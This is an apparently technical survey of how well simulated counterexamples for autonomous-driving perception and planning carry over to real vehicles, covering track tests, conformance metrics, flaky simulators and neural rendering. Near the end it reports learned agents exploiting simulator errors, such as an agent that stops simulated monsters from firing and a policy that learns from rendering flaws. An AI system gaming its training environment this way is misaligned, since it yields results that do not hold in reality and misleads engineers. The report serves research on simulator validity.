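The track was part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The researchers scanned it with lidar and cameras and built a digital copy (a "digital twin") in the LGSVL simulator. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an older version of Baidu's driving software, which detected obstacles from lidar data. In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway, and then walks on.

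A Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 s), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 s). The specification was

$$G(\text{dist} > 2.5),$$

with the distance in metres between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian. The car's bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its side only 0.95 m, so a pedestrian beside the car can violate the specification without a near-collision.

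VerifAI ran 1,294 tests in the simulator, and about 2% were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three had passed but lay close to failures in the semantic feature space (M1 to M3), and two had passed and had only safe neighbours (S1 and S2). The researchers left out a second group of failures, in which the pedestrian sets off late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

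On the track, a motor pulled a dummy across the road, and someone started the motor by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
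| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Tests that failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and tests that passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 (93.3%). In the first run of F1, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy stood still, and finally hit it.

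The samples are small, so the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 24% to 91% for the first proportion and 68% to 99.8% for the second. They should be wider still, because they assume independent runs, and the eight runs in the first group repeat only two tests. The first proportion also depends on the threshold. One run of F2 violated the specification by only 6 cm, so a limit of 2.4 m would lower the count to 4 of 8.

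The simulator still seems to have told the researchers something. If every track run had been equally likely to be unsafe, the chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among the eight runs of F1 and F2 is

$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}\binom{15}{1} + \binom{8}{6}}{\binom{23}{6}} = \frac{868}{100{,}947} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The simulated margin predicted the track results poorly, though. M3 had the second-largest margin of the seven tests, 3.35 m, but was the only test that passed in simulation and led to a violation on the track. Fremont and colleagues had classed it as marginal because nearby tests had failed. This is only one run, but it suggests that an engineer should check the results of nearby tests as well as a test's own robustness value.

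### Which part of the software failed?

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe runs and proposed a cause for each.

| Run | Proposed cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| F1, first run | perception | Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second |
| F2, first run | prediction | Apollo expected the pedestrian to walk around the car |
| F1, second run; F2, third and fourth runs; M3, first run | planning | Apollo alternated between yielding and overtaking |

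Only one of the six failures came from perception, although it was the one that ended in a collision. A search that minimises the distance to a pedestrian can find any weakness that brings the car too close, and here the weakness was usually in the planner. The older search tools in the MoDitector study had the same problem, so engineers who want to find perception errors need a search that targets them.

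The two unsafe runs of F1 also had different causes, despite having the same settings. So a simulated failure may "recur" on the track without the same misdetection recurring. The published causes cover only the track runs, and they are hypotheses, because the researchers did not repeat any run while giving the planner the dummy's true position.

### When does a simulated margin carry over?

With enough accuracy, a simulator could support a guarantee instead of a prediction. Suppose an engineer knows that the distance to the obstacle in a real run never differs from the simulated distance by more than $\delta$ metres. Then the real robustness value can't be lower than the simulated one by more than $\delta$:

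$$\rho_{\text{real}} \ge \rho_{\text{sim}} - \delta.$$

A bound of this kind is called conformance. In the emergency brake example from the beginning, prompt detection gave a robustness value of 8 m and late detection gave −2 m. If $\delta$ is 3 m, the real car keeps a margin of at least 5 m with prompt detection, so it also passes. With late detection its robustness value is between −5 m and 1 m, so the simulated failure might not occur in reality.

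Comparing two runs moment by moment would make $\delta$ needlessly large. If a real car follows exactly the same path as the simulated one at 18 m/s, but half a second later, the two are 9 m apart at every moment. The Skorokhod distance avoids this by allowing small shifts in time. For two runs $x$ and $y$ it is

$$d(x,y) = \inf_{r}\ \max\left(\sup_t |r(t) - t|,\ \ \sup_t \lVert x(t) - y(r(t)) \rVert\right).$$

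Here $r$ is a retiming, which matches each moment of one run to a moment of the other without changing their order. For a given retiming, the formula takes the largest time shift in seconds and the largest remaining position difference in metres, and keeps the larger number. The Skorokhod distance is the smallest result that any retiming gives. For the car that runs half a second late, it is at most 0.5.

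The metric counts one second as equal to one metre, which is a choice of units. Because it measures the worst moment of a run, it can support a guarantee. If a distance must *always* stay above a limit and the runs record that distance, shifts in time do no harm because they don't change the minimum. A requirement with a deadline would also need some slack in the deadline.

To measure the gap at GoMentum, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate position data, worked out when and how the dummy had really moved, and simulated each run five times with those values. (The study prints the label S3 for one of them, although it has no test of that name.)

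| Track run | Skorokhod distance, real to simulated | Skorokhod distance between repeated simulations |
|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 |
| F1, run 1 | 10.88 | 3.67 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 |

The largest simulated margin among the seven tests was 3.45 m, less than the smallest distance between a real run and its simulations, which was about 5. So none of the simulated passes guarantees that the real car would pass. The figures are also averages over the five simulations, whereas a guarantee needs an upper limit that holds for scenes nobody has driven.

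Even a smaller gap might not have been enough, because the measured distances cover only the car's path. If the car arrives a second late, a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s will be a metre further on. A guarantee about the distance between car and pedestrian has to allow for both the difference in the car's path and the pedestrian's movement during the delay.

A worst-case measure is a strict test of a simulator because it records only the largest difference. Fremont and colleagues also used dynamic time warping, which averages the difference over the whole path, and got values between 0.90 and 1.39. The simulated car mostly drove much like the real one, but was several metres or seconds off where the two differed most.

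### Where the differences come from

Some of the mismatch at GoMentum came from the track tests rather than the simulator. The person starting the dummy could be early or late, and satellite positioning errors could change where the car began. Repeating the simulations with the measured timing reduced this error but did not eliminate it. In the simulator, Apollo would not drive from the real car's starting position, so the researchers had to move that position slightly.

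Another part of the difference between simulation and reality came from physics. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The simulated lidar also returned fewer points, and the simulated camera images were synthetic. Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the laboratory, which may have changed how quickly it reacted.

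The last source is nondeterminism, meaning that identical inputs can lead to different runs. LGSVL is deterministic, so the differences between repeated simulations must come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. For F1, these differences reached 3.67, more than the largest simulated margin in the study. A test that passes in simulation with a margin of 3 m may therefore fail even when it is simulated again.

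Which of these differences matter depends on the test. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, argue that a simulator can be valid enough for a stated purpose, but never valid in general. For example, a simple model of the car's movement may be enough for some tests but not others. They report that experts still commonly judge validity by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by eye, which gives no objective evidence for a safety case.

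### Identical simulations with different results

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this in five combinations of driving software and simulator. They ran each test several times, which gave scores $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and defined two kinds of flakiness. Soft flakiness is the spread of the scores,

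$$\max(f_1, \dots, f_n) - \min(f_1, \dots, f_n),$$

and hard flakiness means that at least one score passes and at least one fails.

The share of tests with hard flakiness ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the combination and the requirement, and was lowest for the combination that tested only lane keeping. In one example, the driving software Pylot avoided a bicycle in one run of the CARLA simulator but hit it in another, and both runs looked realistic. In a second example, a car left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a car park and hit a building. An engineer could discard the second kind of failure as a simulation fault, but not the first.

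Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, using driving software that should not itself vary between runs. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number or type of violations changed between runs. At one four-way junction, the car passed through safely, got stuck facing another car, hit that car, or hit both that car and a motorcyclist, depending on the run. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave the same results every time, which makes its failures easier to reproduce but does not show that the simulation is accurate.

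*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA strayed up to 59 cm from their average path when the same scene was run repeatedly. They stayed within 1 cm only if the computer was at most 75% busy and the simulation stopped at the first collision. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processes as causes of such variation between runs.

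Flakiness can make a search miss failures, because the search usually simulates each scene only once. If a scene fails in 30% of its runs, a single run has a 30% chance of finding the failure, and five runs have a chance of $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. When Amini and colleagues repeated each randomly chosen test and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs, but needed more simulation.

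Variation between runs of the same scene also weakens fault localisation, the method from the TaxiNet study that reruns a failure with true values in place of the network's estimates. Suppose a scene crashes in 30% of its runs whatever the network detects. After one crash, a single rerun with true positions will be safe 70% of the time, and an engineer will wrongly blame perception. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the scene many times with the network's estimates and many times with true positions, then comparing how often each version crashes.

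### The same tests in two simulators

If two simulators give different results for the same test, at least one of them must be wrong about the real car. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The researchers tested PeVi, a system that warns the driver about pedestrians, on a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. A genetic algorithm generated 400 dangerous tests in each simulator by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. The researchers counted a violation if the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian whom PeVi had not detected.

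The search found 229 violations in PreScan, and 78 of them (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. It found 236 violations in Pro-SiVIC, and 212 of them (90%) recurred in PreScan.

Most of the disagreement had causes other than perception. Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. PeVi gives warnings but never brakes, so its detections could not have changed the car's path. The difference must come from how the simulators move the car and the pedestrian, or from the timing of the runs. In the other 45 cases, the two still came dangerously close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC and not in PreScan.

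The simulators also revealed different weaknesses. A decision tree linked most PreScan violations to car speeds above 68 km/h, while the tree for Pro-SiVIC linked them to the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only common finding was that every test with the car at 72 km/h or more led to a violation. An engineer's requirement for PeVi would therefore have depended on which simulator they used. The results differed even though the researchers had simplified the scenes to an almost empty road to make them match.

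Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) does this for lane keeping and prioritizes failures on which two general-purpose simulators agree. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin of the vehicle better than either simulator alone, though a digital twin is still a simulation. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) builds on the same idea that results are more reliable where simulators agree.

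Keeping only the failures that appear in both PreScan and Pro-SiVIC would mean discarding 151 of the 229 violations found in PreScan, and nobody knows how many of those 151 could happen on a road.

### Spurious failures and missed failures

A simulator can produce a spurious failure, which has no counterpart in the real system, or miss a failure that the real system has. The GoMentum runs fall into four groups.

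| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

The three runs at the top right look like spurious failures, but F1 and F2 each also produced unsafe runs. The simulator correctly predicted that the car could fail in these tests, though it did not fail every time.

Zhao and colleagues point out that spurious failures may be tolerable while missed ones are catastrophic. A spurious failure wastes an engineer's time or leads to a repair the car didn't need, but a missed failure remains in the car unrepaired.

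Track tests chosen from simulated failures all fall in the top row of the table, so they measure only how often a simulated failure does not recur on the track. The bottom row, for tests that were safe in simulation, comes from 15 runs of five tests that the researchers picked by hand, three of them near known failures. About 1,268 of the 1,294 simulated tests were safe. If the 15 runs had been a random sample of these, the 95% interval for the share that would be unsafe on the track would be 0.2% to 32%, or between 2 and about 400 tests. The simulator found only about 26 failures, so it may have missed a few or many times more than it found.

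Measuring how often simulation misses failures requires track runs of randomly chosen tests that passed in simulation. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes 300 runs without a failure to show that fewer than 1% would be unsafe. At 25 runs per half day, that is 12 half days of driving for one pedestrian at one intersection, plus setup time. A track can also test only what its equipment can stage, and the GoMentum equipment could not easily reproduce one group of failures.

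Comparing overall failure rates is easier, and Zhao and colleagues propose a formal test for it. A simulator passes if its estimated failure rate is within a chosen tolerance of the rate on real roads, with a chosen level of confidence. Their example uses made-up near-miss rates of 3.4% on the road and 2.25% in simulation. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a required confidence of 95%, the simulator fails because the calculated probability that the rates are within tolerance is only 83%. An improved simulator with 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) just passes.

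Zhao and colleagues warn that a simulator can have a similar failure rate to real driving but produce different failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scenes fail on the road and a different 20 fail in the simulator. The rates are identical, but every simulated failure is spurious and the simulator has missed every real one. If failures are rare, a small sample of real driving will usually contain none, and almost any simulator with a low failure rate will match it.

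### A model car and its digital twin

A small car on an indoor track makes it practical to run the same tests in simulation and in reality, including tests that pass in simulation. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a 1:16 scale car on an 11 m track and a simulated copy of both. A neural network steered the car from camera images, and its only task was to stay on the track. The researchers tested three network designs and disturbed the images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, at five strengths each, which gave 285 pairs of simulated and real runs.

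In 165 pairs (58%), the result was equally severe for the real and simulated cars. The real car did worse in 76 pairs and the simulated car in 44. Which car did worse depended on how the image was changed. When the researchers changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps without leaving the track, while the real car completed only 7. When they reduced the resolution, the real car did slightly better, with 35 successful laps against the simulated car's 30.

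The result reversed with adversarial images, which the researchers computed to push the steering to one side. The simulated car did worse in 16 of these 36 pairs, and the real car did worse in none. One network design, Chauffeur, failed in 8 of 12 simulated runs and in none of the real ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real camera images disrupts the computed pattern. A search for adversarial images in this simulator would therefore report many spurious failures.

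In the same study, 25 of the 86 tests that passed in simulation (29%) failed with the real car. These tests used deliberately damaged images, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary driving. The researchers also trained one network on simulated images and another on real ones, and ran each test only once in each setting. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the networks or from chance rather than from the simulator.

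In undisturbed driving, the distributions of the networks' steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and the real world, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the track did. The real car drove less smoothly, possibly because of noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have suggested that the simulator matched reality.

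Stocco and colleagues found that the network's uncertainty in simulation helped to predict which tests would pass there but fail with the real car. They measured uncertainty by running the network repeatedly on each image, with random parts of the network switched off, and recording how much the steering angle varied. Of the 86 tests that passed in simulation, 42 had uncertainty above the median for all simulated runs, and these included 21 of the 25 that failed with the real car. Running only those 42 on the track would have halved the work but missed four failures.

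## Can simulated sensor data be checked against real data, or made close enough to it?

A simulator's errors in how a vehicle moves are fairly easy to limit, because engineers can measure the real brakes and a small error in the model causes a small error in the result. In the toy example, the car needs 36 m to stop from 18 m/s. If the simulator makes the brakes 5% too weak, the car needs 1.4 m more.

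Camera images are harder to check against real data. An image contains 1.8 million numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of them a network relies on. A slightly wrong road texture could make the network miss the stopped car in every image and cause a crash. A person comparing the simulated image with a photograph might not notice the error.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) tested one driving system in simulation, changing only the images. The car consistently failed to complete the scenario with ordinary images from CARLA. When the images came from a model learned from real recordings, it completed every run and its path was closer to the real car's. The results are preliminary, but a search that used CARLA's images would probably have reported a spurious failure.

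Scenic doesn't solve the problem that simulated sensor data can differ from real data, because it leaves the details of rendering to the simulator, as Fremont and colleagues note. An engineer can look for real images that match the scene where the simulated failure occurred, or build the simulated images from real ones.

### Searching recorded drives for the same scene

Collections of recorded driving such as nuScenes include labels for the position, heading and type of each object. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) uses a Scenic program to search these labels. Such a program normally generates scenes, but here an algorithm checks whether it could have generated a given recorded scene. An engineer can then run the network on the matching real images and see whether it fails on them as it did in simulation.

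A recorded scene matches the program if each object in the program can be paired with a different object in the recording, and the program gives that pairing a probability density above zero. The recording may contain extra objects. The algorithm ignores any feature that appears only in the program or only in the label.

An example program places a car 4 to 10 m ahead of the camera car, outside any intersection.

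1. Pair each object in the program with an object in the recording.
2. Sort the features so that each comes after the ones it depends on. The other car's position depends on the camera car's position and heading, so those two come first.
3. Turn the first feature into a formula and give it to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. If the label puts the camera car at (412, 87), the formula is

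$$\text{On}(\text{road}, x, y) \ \wedge\ x = 412 \ \wedge\ y = 87,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". It has a solution only if that point is on the road.

4. If there is no solution, try another pairing. If there is one, fix the feature at its recorded value and test the next feature. For the other car's position, the solver looks for a gap between 4 and 10 m that puts the car where the label says it is.
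5. When all features have passed, check the `require` conditions, here that the other car is outside any intersection.

Testing features one at a time keeps the formulas small. A single formula for the whole program would be too hard to solve except in toy examples. Some features still have to be tested together. For example, a program might place two cars relative to the same random spot on the kerb. The label doesn't contain that spot, so the solver has to find one that explains both cars' positions.

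The program also needs some tolerance, because real cars are almost never exactly parallel to the road and a program that required this would match almost nothing. Several of the test programs therefore allowed headings up to 15° off the road's direction.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 700 nuScenes images from Boston, each with at most four objects. Three people searched the same images by hand.

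| Scenario | Images chosen by all three people | Images returned by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing the camera car or side-on to it | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing in front of the camera car at an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against traffic, with a vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two-lane road with two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

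The algorithm returned all 49 images that the three people agreed on, and 20 more. Twelve of the extra images were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight, all in the first scenario, came from wrong labels, such as one that put a pedestrian in the intersection when the image showed them on the pavement nearby. So 61 of the 69 returned images (88%) were correct. The comparison may overstate the algorithm's advantage over the people, because an image counted as missed even if two of the three people chose it.

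The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, or at least 68 minutes for all five. A person needed about an hour, so the method saves labour more than time.

The algorithm takes much longer on crowded streets because there are more ways to pair the program's objects with those in the recording. If a program has four objects and a recording has 20, there are $20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 = 116{,}280$ possible pairings. The algorithm skips pairings that begin with a combination it has already ruled out, but its runtime still grew exponentially with the number of objects. When Kim and colleagues supplied the correct pairing, runtime grew only about linearly.

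The method also handles only single moments, so it can't search for a pedestrian who hesitates and then walks on. When no images match, as with the car cutting in, the engineer has nothing to check but learns what data to collect. Even if a network makes no errors on the matching images, when there are only seven of them its error rate in such scenes could still be as high as 35%, by the same 95% bound used for simulated runs.

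Labels can also lack a feature that the search needs. The nuScenes labels in this test did not include colour, so a search for traffic cones in front of an orange car would return cones in front of cars of any colour. Even if the network detected those cones, the simulated failure could still occur with real orange cars. Kim and colleagues evaluated only the search and didn't run a network on the matching images to see whether a simulated failure recurred.

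If no recording exists, engineers can sometimes stage the scene. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) tested a system that describes what is inside a car. The researchers rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, using objects such as a phone, a drinks can and a baby seat. For 89% of the features compared, the system was either right in both versions or wrong in both. The scenes were a random sample of passing and failing tests, so the comparison could also reveal failures that the simulation had missed. But the 89% includes both shared successes and shared failures, so if most answers were right, agreement on failures alone could be much lower.

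### Simulators built from recordings

Neural rendering starts with a recorded drive, learns a three-dimensional model of the street, and produces images from new camera positions. One version, the neural radiance field (NeRF), is a learned function that gives the colour and density at each point in space. Another, Gaussian splatting, fills the scene with semi-transparent coloured blobs and is faster to render. The colour of a pixel is

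$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j),$$

where $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of the $i$-th blob along the line of sight. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the colour. Training adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) used a NeRF for closed-loop crash tests. They took 14 nuScenes recordings, removed the moving road users, and put one vehicle back on a course that would lead to a collision after about four seconds. At each step the simulator rendered new images, the driving system planned a path, and a vehicle model moved the car.

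UniAD is a driving system that turns images directly into a planned path but also reports the objects it detects. In simulated tests with a stationary vehicle ahead, UniAD's own plan led to a crash in 87.8% of runs. A simple rule that braked whenever UniAD's detections showed something less than two seconds ahead crashed in only 9.6%. Those detections came from the same kind of rendered images, so poor rendering can't explain most of UniAD's crashes, in which the network detected the vehicle but planned badly.

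NeuroNCAP's renderer can't reproduce rain, and it treats every moving object as rigid, so it can't include pedestrians. A search in NeuroNCAP therefore couldn't find failures like Apollo's late detection of pedestrians. Image quality also falls when objects are very close or when the car moves far from the recorded path.

The recorded path is a problem because many arrangements of blobs can produce the same images. A blob that belongs on the road surface may sit above or below it and still cover the right pixels from the original camera position. From the next lane, the misplaced blobs no longer line up, and the lane markings look bent. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduced this distortion by forcing short stretches of the road to be flat. Training the model to match depth estimates did not help, because badly placed blobs can still produce depth images that look right.

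HUGSIM also replaces other vehicles with models made from all-round scans, since a recording often shows only one side of a car. It runs in real time and offers more than 400 scenarios. *SymDrive* (2025) describes HUGSIM's visual realism as still limited, and adds a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to repair the rendered views. A repaired view may look more natural without being closer to what a camera would have recorded, and usually no real image from that position exists to compare it with.

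### Does the network make the same errors?

Ljungbergh and colleagues report that UniAD's detection score was 0.490 on real images and 0.489 on rendered ones. However, the network can make different errors on two sets of images and still get the same score on both. To tell whether a counterexample is real, an engineer needs to know which car the network missed.

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) measured detection agreement between real images and rendered copies. They ran a detector on both, scored each set of detections as if the other were the truth, and averaged the two scores. They used 111 nuScenes scenes, all in daylight and without heavy rain.

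| Detector | Average precision, real images | Average precision, rendered images | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

All three detectors received the same rendered images. PETR and BEVFormer were almost equally accurate on real images, but PETR's detections changed far more when the images were synthetic. A simulator can therefore be good enough for one network but not another, so engineers need to repeat the comparison for the network they are testing. UniAD's smaller gap was measured on 14 selected recordings, with pedestrians and distant objects left out.

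Lindström and colleagues moved the camera sideways to see what happens away from the recorded path. They used versions of the detectors they had retrained to cope better with rendered images.

| Sideways shift | Agreement, BEVFormer | Agreement, PETR | Agreement, FCOS3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 77.4 | 71.3 | 61.6 |
| 1 m | 68.3 | 63.5 | 42.6 |
| 2 m | 59.5 | 53.8 | 39.7 |

Two metres is less than a full lane change. But these figures measure more than rendering quality. No real images exist from the shifted positions, so the comparison uses detections from the original position, adjusted for the shift. Even with perfect rendering, the network might detect different objects from the new position, because one car may now hide another.

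An experiment with a network that maps road markings suggests that unfamiliar views explain part of the decline. When the researchers turned the cameras by 90°, the network's score fell from 26.6 on real images to 5.2. After training that included rotated views, it scored 17.3 on the same kind of image. The training may also have made the network less sensitive to rendering flaws, so the two causes are hard to separate.

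Retraining a detector on synthetic images makes its outputs on real and simulated images agree more closely, but it can also reduce the detector's precision on real images. When PETR was retrained on images altered to look like NeRF output, its agreement rose from 55.4 to 67.9, while its precision on real images fell from 38.6 to 31.4. The test results would also apply only to the retrained network.

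### Generative world models

A generative world model learns from video to produce the next images, often in response to the car's actions. It isn't tied to one recorded path, so it can show situations that nobody filmed. But it may leave out or move an object that the test scene should contain. If a car is missing from the generated image, the test would count a detector's correct report of no car as a mistake.

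*ZYT-World* (2026), which presents a world model for driving tests, runs the same detector on generated and real video and compares the detected objects. It also checks whether text in the images, such as on signs, is still readable. The paper describes these measures as proxies that can't replace a closed-loop test of the driving system.

Other road users have to behave plausibly too. *ReactDrive* (2026) points out that a model can generate realistic video without showing how other drivers would respond to the test car. If the test car brakes and the car behind drives on, the search may report a rear-end crash that a real driver would have avoided. ReactDrive predicts other drivers' responses, then uses them to guide the video generation.

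### Appearance, errors or outcomes?

Researchers disagree about whether "close enough" should be judged by how the images look, which errors the network makes, or what the vehicle does. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared driving behaviour, and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 used more than one family of measures, so most could not show whether better images lead to more reliable test results.

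**Appearance** is the easiest to measure because it doesn't involve the network under test. Lindström and colleagues found that two appearance scores, LPIPS and FID, were good indicators of detection agreement. LPIPS compares pairs of images, while FID compares the statistics of two collections of images, so it doesn't need matching real images. Both are therefore useful for rejecting poor simulators. But these correlations use averages over whole recordings, which one badly drawn car hardly changes.

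**The network's errors** are closer to what an engineer wants to know, but many errors are harmless. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested one planner on real and synthetic views. On the synthetic views, its perception score was clearly lower (37.6, down from 46.0), but its driving score was nearly as high (61.0, down from 62.3).

Comparing **outcomes** avoids penalising harmless errors, but outcomes can match for the wrong reasons. At 10 m/s the toy car stops safely whatever its camera detects, so a safe result in both simulation and reality doesn't show whether the simulated images are accurate. A planner that ignores obstacles may crash with both good and bad images. Average driving scores can also match when the failures occur in different scenes. *SaLF* (2025) avoids this last problem by giving the planner the real and simulated versions of the same data and measuring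 how far apart the resulting five-second paths end.

A fourth proposal is to check whether the network relies on the same parts of the real and synthetic images. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small change to each image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The changed pixels form a map of what the output depends on, and the researchers compare the real image's map with the synthetic image's. They tested 96 pairs of scenes with ten image generators and three networks, for 2,880 comparisons in total. In 426 of them (15%), the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and output agreement, but the maps differed strongly. In a separate set of scenes, output agreement had almost no correlation with the similarity of the maps.

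These maps are hard to interpret because two ways of computing them ranked the generators differently for two of the three networks. The appearance score compared each synthetic image with a computer-graphics target, not the photograph. The study didn't test whether different maps lead to different crashes, so a mismatch between maps is a reason to investigate a simulated result but not to reject it.

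Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to suit the claim, which seems right for falsification. An engineer who claims that a simulated misdetection would also happen in reality has to show that the network makes the same error on a comparable real image. If the claim is that the misdetection causes a crash, the engineer also has to compare the vehicle's behaviour in simulation and in reality.

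### When the search finds the simulator's flaws

All of these measures are usually averages over scenes that someone selected, but a search seeks out the scenes with the lowest robustness values. Suppose that rendering flaws hide a car in 1% of simulated scenes, and that the real network misses a car in 0.1% of scenes. The simulator would be right about 99% of the time, but even in a random sample, about ten out of eleven misdetections would be spurious. A search with feedback could find a higher share of spurious ones, because the flaws tend to cluster, for example far from the recorded path, and the sampler would learn to favour those regions.

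A system trained inside a learned simulator can exploit the simulator's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned copy of a video game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the copy from shooting any fireballs. These movements did not stop the monsters in the real game.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found the same weakness in learned simulators that had predicted new recordings accurately. The simulators' training data contained 10,000 rows of walking and no falls. Walking policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes outside them. Training had led the policies to movements far from anything in the recordings, where the simulators' predictions were wrong.

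Falsification favours simulator errors that make the system look bad, whereas training favours those that make a policy look good. The typical result in falsification is therefore a spurious failure. Errors that make the system look good are also harmful, and they are harder to notice. If the renderer draws distant cars too clearly, the robustness values in those scenes are high, and the sampler moves away from failures that the real system would have.

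Rendering flaws can even help a driving system pass a simulated test. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a simulator that shifts recorded images to show the road from a new position. The flaws grow with the distance from the recorded position, and shifts usually have to stay below 4 m. A policy trained on these images learned to predict what it should do next from the flaws, which are absent from real camera images.

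An ordinary benchmark may not reveal faults in simulated sensor data. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a fault that replaced the simulated camera image with a three-by-three mosaic, without an error message. The fault was frequent when the software used search to plan but rare in the official benchmark, so someone who had checked only the benchmark would probably have trusted the images.

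One response is to look for a simulator's worst errors instead of its average ones. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a simulator against an opponent that looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest gap between its real and simulated performance,

$$\max_\pi \left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M})\right|,$$

where $M$ is the real world, $\widehat{M}$ the simulator and $V$ the expected result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) sets a different standard, under which a simulator is safe if it never reverses the order of two policies, making the worse one look better. Checking either standard directly requires real results for the policies in question, and a search tends to end up where real data is scarce.

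Engineers can check the scenes that a search returns by looking for matches in recorded drives, rendering them in a second simulator, or seeing whether the failure disappears when the car stays within a metre of the recorded path. These checks can expose spurious failures, but they can't find real failures that the search missed because of the renderer.
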